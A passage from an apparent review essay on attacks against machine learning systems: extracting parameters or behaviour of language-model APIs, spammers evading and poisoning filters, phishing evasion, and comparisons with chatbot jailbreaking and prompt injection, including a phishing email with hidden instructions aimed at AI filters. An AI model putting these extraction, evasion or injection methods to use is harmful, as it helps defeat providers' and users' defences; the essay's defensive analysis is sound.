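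On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models, and rounding every estimate to a multiple of 128 helped a little. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%, so a typical error could make a 100-billion-parameter model look like one with 47 billion or 153 billion.

The attack also needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, which would cost over $200,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. Carlini and colleagues had found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo for $800 or less. The newer restrictions therefore seem to have made the width much more expensive to find and the answer less reliable. Timing might be harder to use on a busy commercial service, where delays also depend on other customers' requests.

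An attacker may not need any probabilities to estimate a model's size. Ellis and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Li in which the attacker asks the model obscure factual questions and compares its score with those of open models of known size. The method relies on the fact that larger models can memorise more facts. A provider can hardly block it without making its model worse at answering questions.

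If a service still lets users add a bias to scores, the chosen tokens can also reveal the scores' exact values. Earlier attacks recovered only the differences between scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that this shared amount leaks too. When a computer adds a bias to a score, the rounding error depends on the size of the score, and this sometimes changes which token is chosen. An attacker who knows the number format and the range of possible scores can recover a pair of scores exactly with at most 52 queries. The method worked on all 128 test inputs for a small open model in each of three popular programs for running such models. In a separate experiment, tokens alone were enough to extract a small model's last layer, up to the same kind of unknown mixing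 as before.

Recovering layers beneath the last one remains difficult. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to do it, because those layers aren't linear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) proposes a way to detect one feature of the layer just below the last, a bottleneck that limits how many independent ways the hidden states can vary, but this reveals much less than recovering that layer's parameters would.

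Fine-tuning services, which let customers train a provider's model further on their own data, could be another source of information. An attacker could extract the last layer before and after fine-tuning to see whether it had changed. Carlini and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it.

### Copying behaviour

An attacker can train their own model to give answers similar to the target's by using the target's answers as training data, as Papernot and colleagues did to build their substitutes. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's parameters or even its architecture.

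The accuracy of such a copy is how often it gives the right answer, and its fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the target. Suppose a target and its copy each classify 90% of files correctly as malicious or legitimate. They agree on every file if they make the same mistakes, but disagree on 20% of files if they never make the same mistake. Either copy would work equally well for someone who wants a free malware scanner, but someone planning to evade the original needs the copy that makes the same mistakes.

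Specialised models can be cheap to copy. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes how researchers copied two commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The embeddings used to train the copies cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere, and the whole project cost less than $300. Cohere's model was easier to copy, probably because it was built on a variant of BERT, a well-known open model, and the researchers started their copy from BERT too. Cohere had revealed the link to BERT by publishing its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

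It is harder to say how well behaviour copying works in general, because the experiments differ so much. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers, the largest group of such studies. Few of the papers stated clearly what the attacker was supposed to know. The reviewers defined 24 settings based on the attacker's data, the detail of the target's answers and whether the two models had the same architecture. They argue that only attacks in the same setting are comparable. No setting had more than 11 papers, and a quarter had none.

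Most of the targets were also easy. All but two of the papers used the small, simple images of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. One method that copied MNIST classifiers failed on CIFAR-10. Most experiments used no more than 50,000 queries, but attacks that used no real images often needed millions, or at least 100 for every image in the target's training set. A service that watches for extraction might cut off a customer it suspects after as few as 100 queries.

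Tests of whether adversarial examples transfer from the copy to the target were just as inconsistent. Across 12 papers, the largest change allowed to an image ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. A copy can look very good for evasion simply because the test allowed large changes. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend always reporting both accuracy and fidelity, and publishing failed attacks.

Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open language models to imitate ChatGPT. The imitations picked up its style but were much less accurate on facts. Better copies may still be possible, especially for someone who has more data and starts with a stronger model.

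### What an extracted copy is good for

Once an attacker has extracted an exact copy of a simple filter, secrecy no longer protects the filter, because the attacker can run a white-box attack on the copy. The copy may also expose private information. Tramèr and colleagues found that a copy of one type of model revealed a lot about individual training examples, because the model stores some of them directly.

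The last layer of a language model is much less useful for evasion. An attacker has to work back through every layer to compute how a change to the prompt affects the output, and all but one are still hidden. Carlini and colleagues say that the stolen layer might improve other attacks, but they didn't test this and saw no immediate practical consequences. The width alone is even less useful. It could help someone choose a substitute with a similar architecture, which can improve transfer, but many quite different models have the same width. Finlayson and colleagues point out that it also doesn't let a competitor improve its own model.

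None of these attacks extracted all the parameters of a leading language model, and even those published in 2026 recovered only one layer or estimated the model's overall dimensions. A competitor who wants a similar product can more easily train a model on the original model's answers. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether extracting parameters adds much to that threat.

Attackers interested in evasion may not need a complete copy of a model, since even rather inaccurate substitutes fooled MetaMind's digit classifier. Oliynyk and colleagues cite an experiment by Okada and colleagues in which, with the same number of queries, an attacker copied a classifier's behaviour more closely on a few categories than on all of them. Someone who wants to get a single kind of file past a filter could therefore use every query on files of that kind.

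## The record of spammers and spam filters

Spammers have attacked machine learning systems for profit since the early 2000s. They usually couldn't see a filter's weights and often didn't know whether a message had arrived. Their history shows how real attackers cope with missing information, although many of the best measurements come from researchers who imitated them.

### Misspellings and innocent words

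Early filters used handwritten rules, such as searching for suspicious phrases. From 2002 many people switched to Bayesian filters, which learn from a user's own mail how strongly each word suggests spam. Anyone could read how these filters worked, but the weights differed from user to user and spammers couldn't see them.

Paul Graham, whose 2002 essay had popularised Bayesian spam filtering, thought spammers could get past such a filter only by adding more innocent words or using fewer suspicious ones. Spammers tried both, and Graham-Cumming (2003), the developer of the free Bayesian filter POPFile, collected their tricks from spam he had read. These included putting spaces between letters, altering spellings, hiding text from the reader, and sending messages that contained only a picture.

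These tricks required only a general idea of how filters work, and at first they did poorly. In August 2003, Graham reported in *So Far, So Good* that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. He had argued in 2002 that spammers couldn't guess the most useful innocent words, such as the names of a person's friends or terms from their work. On this view, private information about each user protected the filter.

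Spam-filter companies disagreed about whether spammers could defeat Bayesian filters by adding words to their messages, and their positions roughly matched what they sold. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noted that two companies with non-Bayesian products said this could work, while a company with a Bayesian product said the added words had little effect.

The private words were less private than Graham had assumed. In the mailing-list post *spam classification breaker* (2004), Graham-Cumming described looking at uncommon words that appeared near his email address on the web. About 40% were "pure ham", words his filter associated only with legitimate mail. A spammer could collect such words while harvesting addresses, without any feedback from the filter. But he tested this only on himself, and he had a large public presence. Someone who rarely writes online would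 be harder to profile.

### One filter trained to beat another

At a 2004 MIT conference, Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on POPFile. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message and used no feedback. Only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

In the second attack, Graham-Cumming sent 10,000 messages to a single user. Each contained random words and a web bug, a remote image that the recipient's email program downloads when it displays the message. From the download, he could tell that the message had passed the filter. He used this information to train a second Bayesian filter to identify which of the added words helped. This gave him a small set of words that could get a spam message through.

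Today this would be called a decision-based attack that used a substitute model. Papernot and colleagues attacked commercial image classifiers in a similar way twelve years later.

The attack was impractical against personal filters. Repeating it for a million users would take 10 billion test messages, and the words that got past one user's filter might not get past anyone else's. A filter that serves millions of people with the same weights is a much better target, because the spammer only has to find the words once.

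A simple defence was to stop email programs from downloading remote images automatically. In *POPFile vs. POPFile*, Atwood welcomed a Windows update that made Outlook Express block images from anyone outside the user's address book. Graham-Cumming warned that delivery errors could provide the same feedback, as Proofpoint's returned messages later did.

Spammers already used web bugs to find out which addresses were active. An article on 150sec says that they also used them to test filters, but it cites no evidence. Graham-Cumming's experiment shows only that the method could work.

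### How many good words a spammer needs

A year later Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much feedback from a filter helps a spammer. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter (a form of logistic regression) on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They then calculated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

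For a spammer without feedback, adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already doing this. Adding the most common English words helped, but it took about 850 to 2,100 of them. It worked better to choose words that were much more frequent in ordinary English text than in a public archive of spam.

With feedback, the spammer could test words one at a time on a message that the filter barely flagged, as in the word filter example. A longer search also ranked the words by strength.

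| What the spammer does | Words needed against naive Bayes (test messages) | Words needed against maximum entropy (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Compares public collections of text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Tests words and keeps the first good ones | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Tests words and keeps the strongest | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The figures in the first row show the spammer's best case, because they come from the source of ordinary text that worked best against each filter. News articles were the best source against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where the spammer would have needed 735 words. A spammer who didn't know which filter they faced could have limited the risk by using a list based on spoken English, which needed 159 words against one filter and 256 against the other. They would then have needed about 50 to 110 more words than if they had known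 the type of filter.

Maximum entropy was the more accurate filter before the attack, missing 31% less spam, but an attacker with feedback could fool it much more easily. It gave a few words very large weights, and an attacker who found those words needed only nine. When Lowd and Meek trained it to use smaller weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words. Demontis and colleagues later hardened their Android malware detector in a similar way.

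The size of the campaign determines whether testing is worthwhile. Lowd and Meek considered it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails through, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. The spammer also needs an account behind the filter, or some other way to see which messages it blocks.

Retraining was the only defence Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, the attacks with feedback got between 63% and almost 100% of the normally blocked spam through. After training on examples of the attacks, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally. This test favoured the defender, since the simulated spammer kept using the old word list. Lowd and Meek assumed, and hoped, that filters could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

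Results also varied between filters that worked on similar principles. Graham-Cumming's 2006 review describes an experiment by Wittel and Wu in which adding 50 common words to a message got it past SpamBayes, a popular free filter, but the same method failed against CRM-114. Critics pointed out that the test messages had unusually little header information, which most Bayesian filters use.

### Pictures of text

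Spammers could also put the sales pitch inside an attached picture, leaving no words for the filter to analyze. Biggio and Roli date this technique, called image spam, to 2005. The idea was slightly older, since Graham-Cumming's 2003 list already included messages consisting of a link to a picture. Image spam became a large problem only in 2006 and 2007.

Spammers who put their message in a picture needed to know only that the filter processed text and not pictures. Defenders responded by comparing a digital fingerprint of each picture with fingerprints of known spam, and by using text recognition to extract the words and pass them to an ordinary filter.

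Spammers then added random noise to the pictures. Noise can change a picture's fingerprint and confuse text recognition while leaving the message readable to people. Biggio and Roli point out that the results resembled CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites were using to keep out spammers' software.

Defenders next trained classifiers on visual features of the images, and image spam later declined. The classifiers may have caused the decline, but spammers may have given up for other reasons, such as the size of image files. At each stage, spammers had adapted to the kind of information the filter used. They did not need its exact parameters, which the filter's owner could have hidden more easily than the kind of information it used.

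### Corrupting the filter's training

Retraining helps against evasion, but it also lets spammers influence what the filter learns. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this on SpamBayes, which had over 700,000 downloads at the time. The attacker sends messages full of innocent words. The filter's owner correctly labels them as spam and trains the filter on them, so the filter starts to treat those words as suspicious.

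SpamBayes gives each word w a raw score

P(w) = s / (s + h),

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. A score near 0 suggests legitimate mail and a score near 1 suggests spam.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and "agenda" appears in 100 of the legitimate messages and 5 of the spam. Its score is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.02) ≈ 0.05. The attacker now sends 101 spam messages containing "agenda". The word then appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, or 2.1%, and its score rises to about 0.51, so it no longer counts in a message's favour. The same attack raises the score of a rarer word even more. If a word appeared in 20 legitimate messages and no spam, its score would rise from 0 to about 0.83.

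SpamBayes adjusts these scores for rare words and combines the most significant ones into a score for the whole message. By default it accepts messages that score up to 0.15, labels those above 0.9 as spam and marks the rest "unsure".

An attacker who knows only the victim's language can put a whole dictionary into each message. Nelson and colleagues tried this with 98,568 English words and with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. Adding 101 attack messages made from either list to a training set of 10,000 made the filter so inaccurate that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it, and a spammer benefits if they turn it off.

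The figure of 1% understates how conspicuous the attack is. When the attack messages made up about 2% of all messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail, so a defender who checked for extremely long messages might notice them.

Knowing more about the victim's mail makes a smaller attack possible. In another experiment, the attacker wanted the filter to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target message and sent 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. This changed how the filter classified 60% of the 20 targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target message out of the inbox 90% of the time.

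Hiding the filter's weights does little against poisoning, because the attacker can change the weights without reading them. The owner's choice of training messages matters more. One defence from Nelson and colleagues measures how each new message affects the filter's accuracy and rejects the harmful ones. It greatly reduced the damage from the dictionary attack, but it requires repeated training, which could take a lot of computation for a large service.

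Poisoning can also help spam get through. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, describe a hypothetical spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends harmless messages with the same words in a different order, and the filter learns to accept those words. They expected the attack to work less well for words that strongly suggest spam, such as "Viagra".

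Another published attack worked but was too inefficient to be practical. In 2006 Graham-Cumming fed a filter spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word, which lowered the spam probability of every other word. He needed 341,700 of these extra messages to get 101 real ones delivered, or about 3,400 for each success. Deleting rare words from the filter's memory would have stopped the attack.

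Real spammers have also tried to poison filters. In the overview *Attacks against machine learning*, Google anti-abuse researcher Bursztein (2018) describes advanced groups that reported large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. These spammers were trying to change the labels, which the attacker in the SpamBayes experiments couldn't do. Bursztein doesn't say whether any attempt succeeded. He recommends limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data, and testing each new classifier on a trusted set of messages before using it.

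### Which tricks lasted

Collections of old spam show what spammers did after filters began to look for a trick. Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six versions of SpamAssassin on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010 for *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), the largest such comparison covered here. SpamAssassin is a free filter that adds up points for each rule a message matches and, by default, flags messages that score 5 or more. The researchers switched off rules that depended on outside information, such as lists of known spam senders.

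Each version's new rules matched the most spam from around the time of its release and less from later years. The table shows some of the largest changes for individual tricks.

| Sign of spam | Share of spam before SpamAssassin looked for it | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fake identification number in the style of Microsoft Outlook | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line entirely in capitals | 13% | 1% |
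| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer identifies itself with what looks like a home internet address | 1% | 7% |
| Sender's name mentions drugs | 1% | 8% |

Most of the tricks that died out were easy to drop, such as incorrect dates and the use of capitals. Spammers who use a botnet, a network of other people's infected computers, find it harder to avoid sending from home internet addresses. This may explain why those addresses became more common in spam even after SpamAssassin started to penalise them, although the researchers didn't test the explanation.

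The pattern is consistent with spammers responding to the filter, but doesn't prove that they did. Developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, and a trick at its peak is likely to become less common anyway. Spammers may also have been reacting to other companies' filters. Calais Guerra and colleagues link the decline of one trick, using HTML code to disguise words, to SpamAssassin's 2004 release, but they also report that the decline began at the end of 2003.

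Old tricks survived alongside new ones. About 41% of the messages in the collection belonged to a group that every version detected fairly well, and this group still made up about 20% of spam at the end of the period. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers used outdated software or still believed in old methods. They also cite Terry Sullivan, who concluded from an earlier analysis of 2,500 messages that spam changes slowly.

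A filter's owner therefore can't simply replace old rules with new ones. If a new version stops checking for an old trick, spammers who still use it will benefit, and others may return to it. The researchers saw possible signs of this in 2010, when the share of spam that an older version detected best began to rise again.

### Public rules and hidden ones

SpamAssassin's rules are public. One rule looks for four misspellings of "Viagra", and a spammer who reads it can choose a fifth. If a spam filter had to be secret to work, we would expect spammers to abandon a trick soon after a rule against it appeared.

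*The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), a blog post, followed one rule to see whether spammers would adapt to it. The rule looked for a particular format in the markers that separate parts of an email. It matched 17.5% of a large spam collection and no legitimate mail. The rule appeared in SpamAssassin's public code in May 2004 and in a released version that September. It remained about as effective for the first four months, then declined slowly, and was still catching a good share of spam in May 2005.

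The post suggests that many spammers may have used pirated software they couldn't update, and that SpamAssassin may not have been worth evading when AOL's filters protected so many more potential customers. Both explanations are guesses, and the example is a very successful rule, chosen deliberately to show that some public rules can last. Still, it is a clear example of attackers mostly not acting, for many months, on a rule they could have read.

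Public code did help people find weaknesses. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) describes an attack that exploits how POPFile counts words. POPFile counts every repetition of a word in a message, whereas SpamBayes counts each word only once. Someone who knows this can design an attack specifically for POPFile, but this example came from a trade journal, not a spammer.

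The best evidence that spammers tested mail on a filter comes from Cutwail, a large botnet. According to Dark Reading, its operators reworked messages until they could evade a filter, which appears to have been their own copy of SpamAssassin. If so, they could test as many messages as they liked and see each exact score without alerting anyone. Cutwail then sent 87.7 billion emails between 30 July and 25 August 2010. *The Underground Economy of Spam*, the underlying study by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, drew on records from the botnet's own servers, so it is much closer to direct observation of attackers than any experiment on a filter.

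Hiding a filter doesn't prevent this kind of testing if anyone can open an account behind it. Researchers who infiltrated another botnet, Storm, found that its operators sent test campaigns to their own accounts to check whether new messages got past filters. The operators didn't need a copy of the filter, though they learned only whether each message got through, and the filter's owner had a chance to see the test messages.

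Gmail's filter is mostly hidden. Bursztein described it in 2018 as a combination of a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and some techniques he kept secret. He advised other companies to give attackers as little feedback as possible, to delay it, and to limit how often they can test. Combining several systems also helps, because a message has to get past all of them.

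Spammers still found ways to exploit Gmail. One discovered that when an email contained several attachments of the same kind, Gmail displayed only the last. He put many reputable web addresses in an earlier, hidden attachment to make the message look respectable to the filter. This is the old trick of adding innocent words. He could discover the weakness by looking at how Gmail displayed his own test messages.

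It's difficult to say how much Gmail gains from secrecy. Google also has far more mail to learn from than the owner of a small server running SpamAssassin, and many more users who report spam, so comparing the two filters' performance wouldn't isolate the effect of secrecy.

### Spam in the age of language models

In 2023 Google announced that Gmail's spam filter was using RETVec, a component that turns words into numbers in a way that tolerates misspellings and look-alike characters. Google said the change increased spam detection by 38%. It also published RETVec's code, so an attacker can study this component even though the rest of the filter is hidden. RETVec addresses a weakness that spammers were already exploiting with altered spellings twenty years earlier.

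Language models have made it easier to write many versions of a message. In 2025 the security company Barracuda and university researchers estimated that by April of that year AI was generating about half of the spam the company detected. The estimate depends on software that classifies text as AI-written or human-written, so the exact share is uncertain. A language model can replace a suspicious phrase without the strange spelling that once gave spam away. But the spammer still needs feedback or a good guess to find a version that will pass a hidden filter.

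Some messages now contain instructions aimed at the filter itself, a form of prompt injection. In August 2025 a security researcher published a phishing email that imitated a Gmail notice and contained hidden instructions, apparently intended to distract any AI system that analysed it. Like the early image spammers, the sender was guessing what kind of system would process the message. A filter that isn't a language model would process the instructions like any other text, and a filter could learn to treat them as a sign of spam. One published message doesn't show how common the method is or whether it works.

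### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

Someone trying to jailbreak a closed chatbot is in some ways in the same position as a spammer. Neither can see the parameters or the exact rules, but both can make progress by trying variations. Spammers did this successfully for years with crude methods, which suggests that hiding a chatbot's parameters won't stop persistent attackers. Feedback also helps both. Lowd and Meek's spammer could reduce the number of added words from 149 to 9 by testing, and the attackers of language models that Nasr and colleagues studied improved their attempts by seeing the results.

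AI companies also retrain their models or update their filters when they find new attacks. The spam record gives some reason to expect this to work against attacks that many people repeat. It also suggests that companies should keep testing for old attacks, since some people never stop using them.

Feedback is much easier to get from a chatbot, however. A spammer had to plant a web bug or open a test account to learn whether a message had arrived, while a chatbot user sees the answer within seconds. The company can't withhold the answer without making the product useless. It can refuse a request without explaining why, which deprives the attacker of some information, but the attacker will still know whether the attempt worked.

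A chatbot provider knows which account made each attempt and can close it, although the attacker may buy another. A spam filter's owner often has no account to close, because botnets send spam from infected computers all over the world. Bursztein reports that limits on testing are a major reason for the black market in accounts and internet addresses.

People are also more likely to report successful spam than successful jailbreaks. When spam reaches an inbox, the annoyed recipient may press the "spam" button, which gives the filter a new labelled example. An attacker who gets a forbidden answer from a jailbreak has no reason to report it, so the company has to find the conversation itself. A spammer must also send the same pitch to enormous numbers of people, which gives the filter many chances to learn it, while someone with a working jailbreak can use it a few times and tell nobody.

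The damage from a single failure may also differ greatly between spam filters and chatbots. During the study of Storm, about 350 million emails advertising a pharmacy led to 28 purchases, or roughly one for every 12 million messages. A filter that misses one spam message in a hundred is good, and the message it misses usually does little harm. The same failure rate might be acceptable for a chatbot that occasionally writes something rude. It would be much more worrying for requests for help with a biological weapon, because one attacker might need only one useful answer.

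Prompt injection resembles spam more closely than jailbreaking does, because the attacker may never see what the victim's AI system does with the hidden instructions, and the victim has a reason to report the attack. But if the system is sold to the public, the attacker can open an account and practise on it first, much as Storm's operators did with their test mailboxes.

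## What other attackers do, and what practitioners report

Spammers send messages to enormous numbers of people, so researchers can collect and study the messages. Most other attackers leave less evidence, and what exists comes mainly from a few companies that shared data, a catalogue of reported cases, and surveys of people who build machine learning systems.

### Phishing pages with blurred logos

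At a 2022 seminar on machine learning security, several attendees from industry said that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues tried to check this in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients or adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's detector of phishing websites, which imitate a well-known company's site to steal passwords and other private data.

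Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe how a commercial detector of this kind works. It's probably the same one, since the two studies share several authors. The detector compares a page's appearance with the real pages of the brands it protects and calculates a confidence score for the page being an imitation. The company treats pages with high scores as phishing and those with low scores as harmless. Pages in between go into a queue for security staff to inspect.

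In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. They examined 100 of the remaining pages more closely and found tricks such as blurred logos and patterned backgrounds. These tricks don't require gradients, and phishers have known them for decades.

It's hard to tell from a finished page what its maker intended, since a blurred logo could be a deliberate trick or just a bad copy. The way the pages were selected is a bigger problem, because a page whose attack worked completely would get a low score, pass as harmless and never reach the queue. An attacker with a good substitute model would aim for such a low score, as Biggio and colleagues did when they continued their descent well past the threshold. The 9,000 uncertain pages are therefore a poor place to look for the most skilful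 attackers.

The tricks also made phishing pages easier for people to spot. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed screenshots to 470 people and asked which pages were genuine. Half saw ordinary phishing pages among the genuine ones, and the other half saw phishing pages altered to evade a detector instead. The researchers made some of the altered pages themselves and took others from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected. People spotted the real attackers' pages more often than ordinary phishing pages. Of the researchers' own four alterations, only adding typing errors made a page easier to spot.

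Better disguises were therefore available, and they didn't require gradients either. All the participants knew the study was about phishing, which probably made them more suspicious than usual. Draganovic and colleagues didn't tell their own 126 participants this. Some of the pages that had got past the detector fooled almost all of them, including people who worked in IT, but they easily recognised other pages as phishing.

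### Avoiding the model altogether

A phisher can also keep the detector from seeing the page. *PhishLumos* (2025), which proposes a system for tracking phishing campaigns, used pages that analysts at Japan's national computer emergency response team had confirmed as phishing between January 2023 and March 2025. Automated scanners often failed to retrieve the phishing content. Of the sites where they failed, 38.8% used redirection or cloaking (showing scanners a harmless page and victims the real one), 37.6% were inaccessible or blocked the scanner, and 23.5% showed content with no clear sign of malice. Some of the inaccessible sites may have already closed, so not every failure was necessarily deliberate evasion.

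In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every layer of security at five companies and that recipients had reported over ten months. The researchers had to build their own tool to get around the cloaking that hid the phishing pages before they could analyse the messages. An attacker who hides a page this way has little use for the detection model's parameters, because the model never examines the real content.

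Large services also put other obstacles in front of their models. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers, which don't necessarily use machine learning, stop attacks at scale, such as those that send many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system responds after a delay, so a spammer may not know which action caused the response, or even that a model was involved. Anyone can open a Facebook account, but an attacker may get very little of the feedback that a query attack needs.

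Their third case is a 2021 contest in which participants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on algorithms from adversarial machine learning. But the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so a phisher who cares more about time than queries might prefer the third-placed team's method, even though research papers usually rank attacks by the number of queries. Because the contest rewarded saving queries, it shows what skilled people can do by hand but not how criminals would choose to spend their time.

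### Would anyone notice a gradient?

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't prove attackers don't use gradients, and say on their poster that perhaps real attackers do. If an attacker uses a substitute model to work out how to disguise a phishing page, the target's records contain the finished page but not how the attacker made it. Investigators may also have no reason to find out, since a company that misses a phishing page wants to block the next one and may not care how the first was made.

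Still, the argument that simple tricks take less effort doesn't depend on detecting attackers' use of gradients. If a blurred logo gets a page past the detector, a phisher has little reason to train a substitute model. This reasoning is strongest for ordinary criminals who can choose among many targets. It applies less to a government or a well-funded group that needs to get past one particular defence, and such attackers are also the most likely to go unnoticed.

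A model isn't necessarily safe just because attackers don't compute gradients. Nasr and colleagues attacked Gmail's file sorter by using the gradient to find promising bytes to change, then testing many possible changes and keeping the best. They point out that an attacker could skip the first step and choose the changes at random. This would take more trials but exploit the same weakness.

Academic research mostly studies a different kind of attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning, 78 considered only deep learning, just three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted the cost of people's work. They recommend that developers also value defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. This is a reasonable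 argument for withholding model details as one layer of protection, but it doesn't show how much that layer helps.

### The cases in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. It includes researchers' demonstrations as well as crimes, so the number of entries isn't a count of real attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) reviewed eight cases, mostly from ATLAS, plus some well-known papers that claimed to show practical attacks. It counted an attack as "real-world" only if someone carried it out with malicious intent against an unwilling organisation. Many of the supposed real-world cases didn't meet this standard.

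Four of the eight illustrate the problem:

- Researchers worked out which files the antivirus product Cylance was designed to trust, then added text from those files to malware so that the product accepted it. They reported the weakness to the company.
- Academics copied a commercial translation model by querying it.
- A badly configured web service exposed a facial recognition company's code and training data. This could have allowed a white-box attack, but the case record describes the leak and not an attack that followed.
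- Academics printed a patterned sticker that a person could wear on a hat to confuse facial recognition.

None of these is a confirmed malicious attack on a model. The list also includes a spam-filter case, apparently the Proofpoint exercise. The most obvious candidate for a real crime is a theft of tax money from a government, which Raff and colleagues classify as black-box evasion.

Raff and colleagues' selection makes real attackers look rarer than they are. They left out cases in which people used only manual effort, such as the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to write racist posts. If the people from industry are right that most attackers guess, this rule excludes many of the attackers we would most expect to find. Raff and colleagues chose the rule because they wanted to know whether companies need protection against automated attacks, but the eight cases can't show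 how often people attack machine learning systems by any method.

Raff and colleagues use the rarity of attacks to argue that most companies shouldn't pay for more robust models. Suppose a model has accuracy A, a fraction p of its inputs are attacks, and making it robust reduces its accuracy by z. An ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. They assume that every attack works on the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets other inputs wrong. If training costs nothing extra, the two models are equally good when

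z = c_a · p · A / (c_n · (1 − p) + c_a · p).

When both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to z = p · A. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the company should give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. But if a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss rises to 8.7 points, and a robust model with 86.3% accuracy would be just as good.

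The result therefore depends on p and c_a, which a company often doesn't know. Raff and colleagues chose values for both by judgement. They set p close to zero for white-box attacks because an attacker with that much access usually has an easier option. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to fool a diagnostic model, for example, could probably change the patient's record instead. They also cite an experiment in which grey-box attacks under realistic conditions succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks.

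They recommend carefully checking a random sample of a model's decisions, which would let a company estimate p from its own data. They also say robust models are worthwhile after a theft of data or code, or when customers run the model on their own machines, as with Cylance. In both situations the company can no longer rely on secrecy.

### Copying a model to save money

Raff and colleagues are also sceptical that competitors would steal a model by querying it. The academics who copied the translation service covered only one pair of languages, but commercial services support over 100 languages. Copying every pair would mean repeating the process more than 5,000 times, each time with a different collection of sentences. A competitor might find it easier to build its own system, which would also avoid the legal risk and the problem of always being behind the original.

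This argument is weaker for general-purpose language models. A competitor that trains on another model's answers doesn't have to copy everything that model can do. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, but it didn't publish evidence outsiders could check. The accusation shows that at least one developer takes large-scale copying seriously. It is much weaker evidence of how often copying happens or how much it helps, because only the provider has the records and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

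### Intrusion detectors that outsiders can't query

A network intrusion detector watches the traffic on an organisation's network for signs of an attack. Outsiders usually can't inspect it or send it test inputs, even without a special policy of withholding access. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) call it highly unrealistic to assume that an attacker could compute a deployed detector's gradients. The attacker also can't set the traffic features freely, because network protocols limit which combinations of values are possible. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, the most practical attacks make simple changes to the traffic without using gradients, queries or any knowledge of the model.

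Their earlier paper, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), described such attacks as especially impractical when the detector's model keeps changing. A weakness that an attacker guesses may disappear before the real attempt.

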